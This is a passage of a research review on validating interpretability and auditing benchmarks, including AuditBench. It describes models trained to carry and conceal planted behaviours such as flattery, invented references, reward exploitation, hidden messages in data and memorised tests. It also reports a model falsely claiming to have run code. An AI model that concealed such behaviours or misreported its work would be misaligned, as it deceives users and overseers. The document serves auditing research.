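An investigator can't find a behaviour that the model doesn't have. In November, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, reported a check of 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which had learned from conversations and concealed the behaviour with KTO. They wanted to choose suitable models for a new auditing method. Before the check, they registered two criteria:

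1. The model shows the behaviour in more than 50% of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it.
2. The rate is clearly higher than for the original Qwen 3 14B. Specifically, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference has to be above 20 percentage points.

In an invented example, a model shows the behaviour 60% of the time and the original model shows it 30% of the time, with a confidence interval of 18 to 42 percentage points for the difference. It meets the first criterion but not the second.

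Seven of the 13 models met both:

| Met the criteria | Did not |
|---|---|
| Scepticism about AI regulation | Agreeing with users' mistakes |
| Withholding help that could harm animals | Flattery |
| Positive feedback for Anthropic's researchers | Subtle self-promotion |
| Invented references | Subtle preference for Russia's interests |
| Encouraging emotional attachment | Reward functions that an AI could exploit |
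| Defending the dignity of objects | Hidden messages in synthetic data |
| Memorising test cases | |

They didn't screen the fourteenth behaviour, which is to become more peppy as a conversation goes on.

A failed audit of one of the six models on the right is therefore weak evidence against the method, because the behaviour may be rare or no more common than in the original Qwen. A claimed success on one of these six should also be checked, since the investigator may have found a fault that the original Qwen already had. Anyone who averages results over all the models should also report the average for the seven that passed.

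The check doesn't overturn AuditBench's published success rates, which come from the Llama models. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each of those models on 50 scenarios and found every behaviour to be stronger than in the untrained Llama. That is a lower standard than the two criteria, so the check would be worth repeating on the Llama models. But at least two of the behaviours that failed in Qwen, flattery and self-promotion, are present in Llama, because the agent reliably identified them there just by chatting.

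Some models may also have failed because of how Kane and colleagues measured the behaviour. AuditBench describes the flattering model's praise as sensible and appropriate, but Kane and colleagues scored it for unwarranted praise of weak work. The model that favours Russia is meant to do so subtly, but a high score requires a conclusion that clearly favours Russian positions. A 50% threshold suits obvious behaviours better than subtle ones, so failing the check doesn't prove that the training had no effect.

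### How realistic are planted behaviours?

Researchers hope that methods that find planted behaviours will also find behaviours that arise in ordinary training. The main reason to doubt this is that fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour may leave unusual traces. Minder and colleagues showed in 2025 that simple comparisons of activations before and after such fine-tuning can reveal the subject of the fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that such traces may make their models easier to audit than models whose faults developed more diffusely.

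Results depend on how a model was trained as well as on the behaviour being tested. *AuditBench*'s results varied more between types of training than between many of the tools. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), a systematic study of how realistic such models are, also concludes that interpretability results depend strongly on the training method. Sheshadri and colleagues argue that nobody knows which type of training produces models most like future ones, so researchers should test a tool on many types rather than trust a success on one.

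Planting a behaviour can also damage the model in other ways. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that a model organism should show its behaviour reliably while remaining about as capable as the model it came from. It also compares what earlier projects measured. Six of them, including *The Model Organism Lottery*, reported how often the behaviour appeared, but only one of the six explicitly reported whether the activations still looked natural. This omission is serious for tests of methods that read activations.

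Zhong and colleagues defend Pando's simple rules by arguing, as InterpBench does, that a failure on an easy test is still informative. They don't claim that a language model stores its policies as decision trees, or that a method which succeeds on Pando will work in a real audit.

Pando's SAEs may have failed because they lack features for the planted rule, since they come from Gemma Scope and were trained on Gemma before it was fine-tuned. Zhong and colleagues tried to keep the activations closer to the original by mixing general text into the fine-tuning data, but they report no significant benefit for the methods that had failed. In the version with web text, the logit lens scored 82.8%, compared with 78.4% for the ten answers alone. The difference is based on only 60 models and may be chance, but it is a reason to repeat the experiment with more models before concluding that the logit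 lens can't help.

Kane and colleagues test behaviours that nobody planted on purpose. Their method fine-tunes a small fraction of a model's parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour and measures how quickly the model adopts it. A model that already has the behaviour in some contexts should need less training. The method requires access to the weights but doesn't read activations.

They tried it on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly released model. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that make the model claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When 5% of its parameters were fine-tuned, the model made the false claims at 64% of the rate it reached when all of them were. The figure was zero for the other two behaviours.

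The result agrees with the search, but the search could have missed prompts that trigger the other two. The method also needs examples of the behaviour that the auditor suspects, and it doesn't reveal when the behaviour occurs. Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often it gives false alarms or compared it with other methods in a realistic audit, where an investigator might do just as well by asking more questions.

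## How are the benchmarks and their results checked?

A benchmark can give wrong results just as a method can, so researchers also test the tests. A good test has four properties:

| Property | Example of a test that lacks it |
|---|---|
| Reliability: it gives the same result when someone repeats it | Two runs on one SAE differ by more than the scores of two different SAEs |
| Discrimination: it separates good methods from bad ones | Almost every SAE scores above 99% |
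| Validity: it measures what it claims to measure | A classifier can read a city's latitude from an activation, and this counts as proof that the model uses the latitude |
| Resistance to shortcuts: nobody can pass it without doing the task | A rule that ignores a feature's explanation scores higher than a model that reads it |

A test can give consistent results (reliability) without measuring what it is meant to measure (validity). Chanin's repeated runs of SAEBench mainly tested reliability. Geng and colleagues tested validity by checking whether faithfulness identifies the better circuit, and Kane and colleagues did so by checking whether AuditBench's models show their planted behaviours.

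### Null controls

A null control applies a method to something that can't contain the claimed finding. If the method reports a finding anyway, its result on the real model means little. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a score for the finding, such as a classifier's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness, and compute it on the real model.
2. Remove whatever the claim is about. For example, give the model random weights, shuffle the labels, or replace the circuit with random components.
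3. Run the whole method again, including any training and tuning.
4. Repeat this *B* times with different random choices, and count the number of runs, *k*, that score at least as high as the real model.
5. Compute *p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

If all 20 null runs score lower than the real model, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. If three of 100 null runs score at least as high as the real model, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.040.

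The right null depends on the claim being tested. Shuffled labels test whether a method can fit noise, and random weights test whether it needs a trained model. Random weights work poorly for faithfulness, because an untrained model has almost no logit difference for a circuit to reproduce. Random circuits of the same size are a better comparison, and MIB includes them. Rotating all the activations is a poor null for a linear classifier, which can learn the rotated directions and keep the same accuracy, but it would be a good control for a claim about single neurons.

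### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested a huge number of locations without correcting for the number of tests. In 1,000 tests of pure noise, about 50 will be significant at the 5% level.

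*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same effect in BERT, an older language model, with randomized weights. The researchers ran 300 film-review sentences through the model and correlated its activations with whether each review was positive. Some correlations were significant, but the researchers had deliberately omitted the usual correction and don't expect the correlations to survive it.

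Other false findings do survive it. In three further experiments, the researchers trained simple probes on the activations and compared each real model with 100 randomised copies:

| What the probe reads | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomised models |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, in BERT | Every layer does better | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech, in BERT | Every layer does better | Only the middle layers are better |
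| Latitude and longitude of places, in Pythia-160m | Every layer does better | The last layers are clearly better |

Random networks do well because much of the information is already in the input. Even with random weights, BERT gives each word its own vector, so a probe can probably learn that "awful" marks a bad review. In the experiment on places, the researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and the output of the last random layer still explained about 38%. Comparing a probe's results only with guessing therefore overstates how much information the layers add. The trained model may still have the information, and in Pythia the trained layers did add some.

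#### Several explanations that fit equally well

Better statistics can't fix every problem. The paper's main argument is that interpretability questions often have no unique answer, which statisticians call non-identifiability. Its example is a network whose input is 0 or 1. Units A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The faithfulness test sets every unit outside the circuit to 0:

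| Circuit | Faithfulness test | Output when the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | – | 1 |
| A and B | Perfect | 1 |
| Only A | Perfect | 1 |
| Only B | Perfect | 0 |

Preferring small circuits doesn't help, because the A-only and B-only circuits are equally small. Setting A to 1 rules out the B-only circuit, and setting B to 1 rules out the A-only circuit. More kinds of intervention can therefore single out one explanation, but in a large network nobody knows beforehand which interventions will do so.

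The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state which behaviour they want to explain, which kinds of explanation they consider and how they measure error. They should then report how well the best explanation fits, how uncertain it is and how it compares with a null. If several circuits fit equally well, they should report all of them. This needn't take much computation, since 20 null runs are enough for a *p* below 0.05, and some nulls need only one forward pass.

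The paper calls beating a random network a low bar. Its experiments cover only probes, so evidence about circuits has to come from other work.

### How much circuits change from sample to sample

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) provides some of that evidence. Méloux is also the first author of the salmon paper, so the two papers aren't independent. Méloux and colleagues studied three tasks in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B. For each task and model, they resampled the original prompts with replacement 100 times and ran EAP-IG on each sample. They also tried new datasets and reworded prompts.

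Two other papers report similar checks. *CircuitSteer* (2026) introduces a method that uses circuits of SAE features to steer a model, and repeats the search for circuits on two samples of examples. The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges that appear in either. *Certified Circuits* (2026) tests a method for image models by running it with 40 random seeds on each of 100 classes, and reports the equivalent overlap between circuits.

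| Models | What changed between runs | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B | Prompts drawn again from the same set | 0.56 |
| The same | New dataset of the same kind | 0.79 |
| The same | Wording of the prompts | 0.80 |
| Gemma-2 2B, two tasks | Sample of examples | 0.58 and 0.77 |
| Image models | Random seed | 0.97 |

Two circuits of 100 edges with an overlap of 0.56 share about 72 edges. Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 such samples, though they stress that the threshold is tentative. The high figure for image models comes from repeated runs of the procedure, so it doesn't show how much the circuits would change with new images.

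Changing the method's settings had an even larger effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama, two variants of attribution patching found circuits of 6 and 9 edges for indirect objects that shared only one edge, an overlap of 0.07. But both circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts. There is little reason to expect two circuits that fail to reproduce the behaviour to match, so this is weak evidence about circuits that do reproduce it.

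Much of the variation between circuits probably arises at the cut-off, where many edges have nearly equal scores and tiny differences determine which ones are included. Scores also vary between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of an edge had a standard deviation of about half its mean, and for EAP's estimates the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. But averaging removes much of this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 3% of the mean. The results of *CircuitSteer* fit this explanation. Its edges varied, but the steering vectors it computed from them were almost the same each time, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97.

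#### Better estimates and different templates

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, blame part of the variation on how EAP-IG averages gradients. It multiplies the total change in an activation by the average slope, even if most of the change happens where the slope is low. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the change in each step by the slope in that step. Suppose an activation moves from 1 to 3.5 with a slope of 0.5, then from 3.5 to 4 with a slope of 2.5:

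EAP-IG: 3 × (0.5 + 2.5) / 2 = 4.5

CEAP: 2.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 2.5

CEAP and EAP-IG were each run on four samples of 1,000 prompts per task. CEAP's circuits generally overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and were about as faithful.

The wording of the prompts had a larger effect. When Wu and colleagues computed a separate circuit for each prompt about subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, and circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. The table shows a higher overlap of 0.80 for reworded prompts, but that figure leaves out subject-verb agreement and compares circuits averaged over whole datasets. A benchmark that averages over templates may therefore be scoring a mixture of several circuits, which is a good reason to publish scores for each template.

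The circuits a method finds can also depend on details that should be irrelevant. According to *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), ACDC's circuits change substantially with the order in which it visits the heads within a layer, and EAP's circuits change with the names in the prompts.

### Calibrating the measurements

A scientist who gets a surprising reading from an instrument will try it on something with a known value. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, applies this habit to a research programme on how models refuse harmful requests and represent moral ideas. Six measurements or assumptions had looked plausible but turned out to be misleading:

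| Measurement or assumption | Check | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| How much of a direction lies in a "moral" subspace, at the token where OLMo-3 decides whether to refuse | Directions known to be moral, and random ones | Known directions scored 0.40–0.47 and the 95th percentile of random ones was 0.56, so a low score no longer counts as absence |
| Random directions as a baseline in Qwen and Llama | The same calculation with every dimension rescaled | A single dimension had made nearly all directions look alike, so the affected comparisons had to be redone |
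| A dominant dimension in Llama distorts results at every token | The decision token examined separately | It was unaffected |
| Sum of the contributions of all heads and MLP layers in OLMo-3 | The actual change in the residual stream | The sum was 3.05 times too large because it skipped a normalisation step, and 0.9999 times the true value after correction |
| GPT-OSS never reverses a refusal when its reasoning excuses the request (0 of 7) | A series of weaker and stronger excuses | The strong ones reversed 6 of 10 refusals |
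| Adding harmful content affects Llama more than removing it, unlike in OLMo-3 | The same patches at layer 12 instead of 16, before Llama has decided | The difference between the models fell from 1.03 to 0.26 |

Known moral directions scored below random ones because the activations at the decision token vary in very few dimensions. The participation ratio estimates how many:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance along one principal component. Four components with equal variance give a PR of 4, and one dominant component gives a PR close to 1. At OLMo-3's decision token, the PR was 14.7. A random direction there typically has an overlap of √(3/14.7) = 0.45 with any three-dimensional subspace. With 3,000 equally important dimensions, the overlap would be about 0.03.

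When a patch's effects look like noise, Reblitz-Richardson recommends measuring a second outcome that the patch ought to affect before concluding that the patch is faulty. In Llama, swapping the content of requests raised refusal in some cases and lowered it in others, but the same patch changed the model's moral judgements consistently. Refusal had little room to rise because Llama already refused 83% to 100% of the unpatched requests.

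A null control overturned another finding, that adding a "harm" direction to Llama's activations switched 23% of its replies between complying and refusing. In a later test against 20 random directions of the same length, the harm direction switched no replies, while the 95th percentile of the random directions' switch rates was 61% or 83%, depending on how strongly the directions were added.

All this evidence comes from one author and one research programme, and each problem appeared in only one or two of the four models. The list also includes only the mistakes that someone noticed. Another mistake had already been published, a claim that late layers are 7 to 15 times as fragile as early ones, when the ratio after rescaling was about 2. The formal checks all missed this mistake, and it was found when someone reread the results afresh.

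### Three standards for an interpretation

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes standards for the claims themselves. Its example is a translation model that turns "the doctor" into the masculine "el doctor" in Spanish. A researcher might claim that a certain neuron makes the model choose the masculine form because the person is a doctor.

- The claim is **falsifiable** if a test could disprove it, for instance by changing the neuron and finding that the translation stays the same.
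- It is **reproducible** if it holds on new data. If all doctors in the original data were men, the neuron might respond to men and not to doctors.
- It is **predictive** if it identifies, in advance, sentences that the model will get wrong.

They rate four families of methods:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which must base their answers on concepts that experts have labelled | Yes | Maybe | No |
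| Attention weights read as explanations | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family of methods meets all three standards. SAEs fail on reproducibility because their features depend on the training data. Lee and colleagues assigned the ratings by judgement rather than by a scoring procedure, and they didn't rate circuit discovery as a separate family. The salmon experiments also give reason for caution about probing's "yes" rating, since a probe may find sentiment in BERT every time but also find it in random networks.

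### The 2026 Reproducibility Challenge

Researchers have had little incentive to repeat each other's work, because replication papers are hard to publish. The BlackboxNLP workshop therefore added a special track for them in 2026. Its organisers include Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, who also worked on MIB.

Participants re-examine a published interpretability result of their choice. BlackboxNLP suggests strengthening the baselines, removing parts of a method to see which ones matter, trying other models or tasks, or measuring the outcome differently. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* limits submissions to six pages plus references, specifies double-blind review, and encourages random baselines and effect sizes. Negative results are welcome.

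The challenge has no fixed list of papers to re-examine. Its page cites seven works as background, including the salmon paper, Gurnee's work on SAE reconstruction errors, and a report that activation oracles are hard to use. It also cites a more encouraging study by Arad and colleagues, which found that SAEs are good for steering if researchers select the right features.

Submissions closed at the end of July, and the workshop was scheduled for 28 or 29 October in Budapest. The results don't yet seem to be publicly available. NeurIPS also opened a broader venue this year. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* announces that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which inspired the one at BlackboxNLP, will be an official conference track on a trial basis.

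### Private test sets and open leaderboards

A private test set makes it hard to tune a method to the test prompts, but the protection weakens with every submission. If a team submits 20 equally good versions whose errors are independent, the best score will on average be almost two standard errors too high. MIB's limit of two submissions a week slows this down.

A score can be invalid even if the prompts are hidden. If the faithfulness metric gives high scores to circuits that never reproduce the model's errors, it will do so on private prompts too. A shortcut that works on the public prompts will also work on the private ones if the same template or software produced both sets.

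For some resources, keeping the answers private matters more than keeping the prompts private. InterpBench publishes the correct edges of every model, so a developer could tune a method to them. AuditBench's 14 behaviours are also public, and a language model trained after their release might have seen the list in its training data. The makers could withhold a few models, but scores on a small private set would be noisier.

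An open leaderboard puts results in one place and makes it harder to compare a new method only with weak ones. It can't show attempts that a team never submitted, or correct for baselines run with different code.

### Checklist for releasing or choosing a resource

1. Has someone run the test several times on the same method and published the spread?
2. What do random components, shuffled labels or an untrained model score?
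3. Does a method that is known to be right come out on top, for example one given the correct edges?
4. Has anyone looked for a simple rule that passes without doing the task?
5. Do the models actually show the behaviour, with room for the score to move both up and down?
6. Do the rankings hold on new samples of prompts and on each template separately?
7. Did the same people run the baselines and the new methods on the same prompts?
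8. Are the code, software versions and results for single prompts public, and is some test material private?
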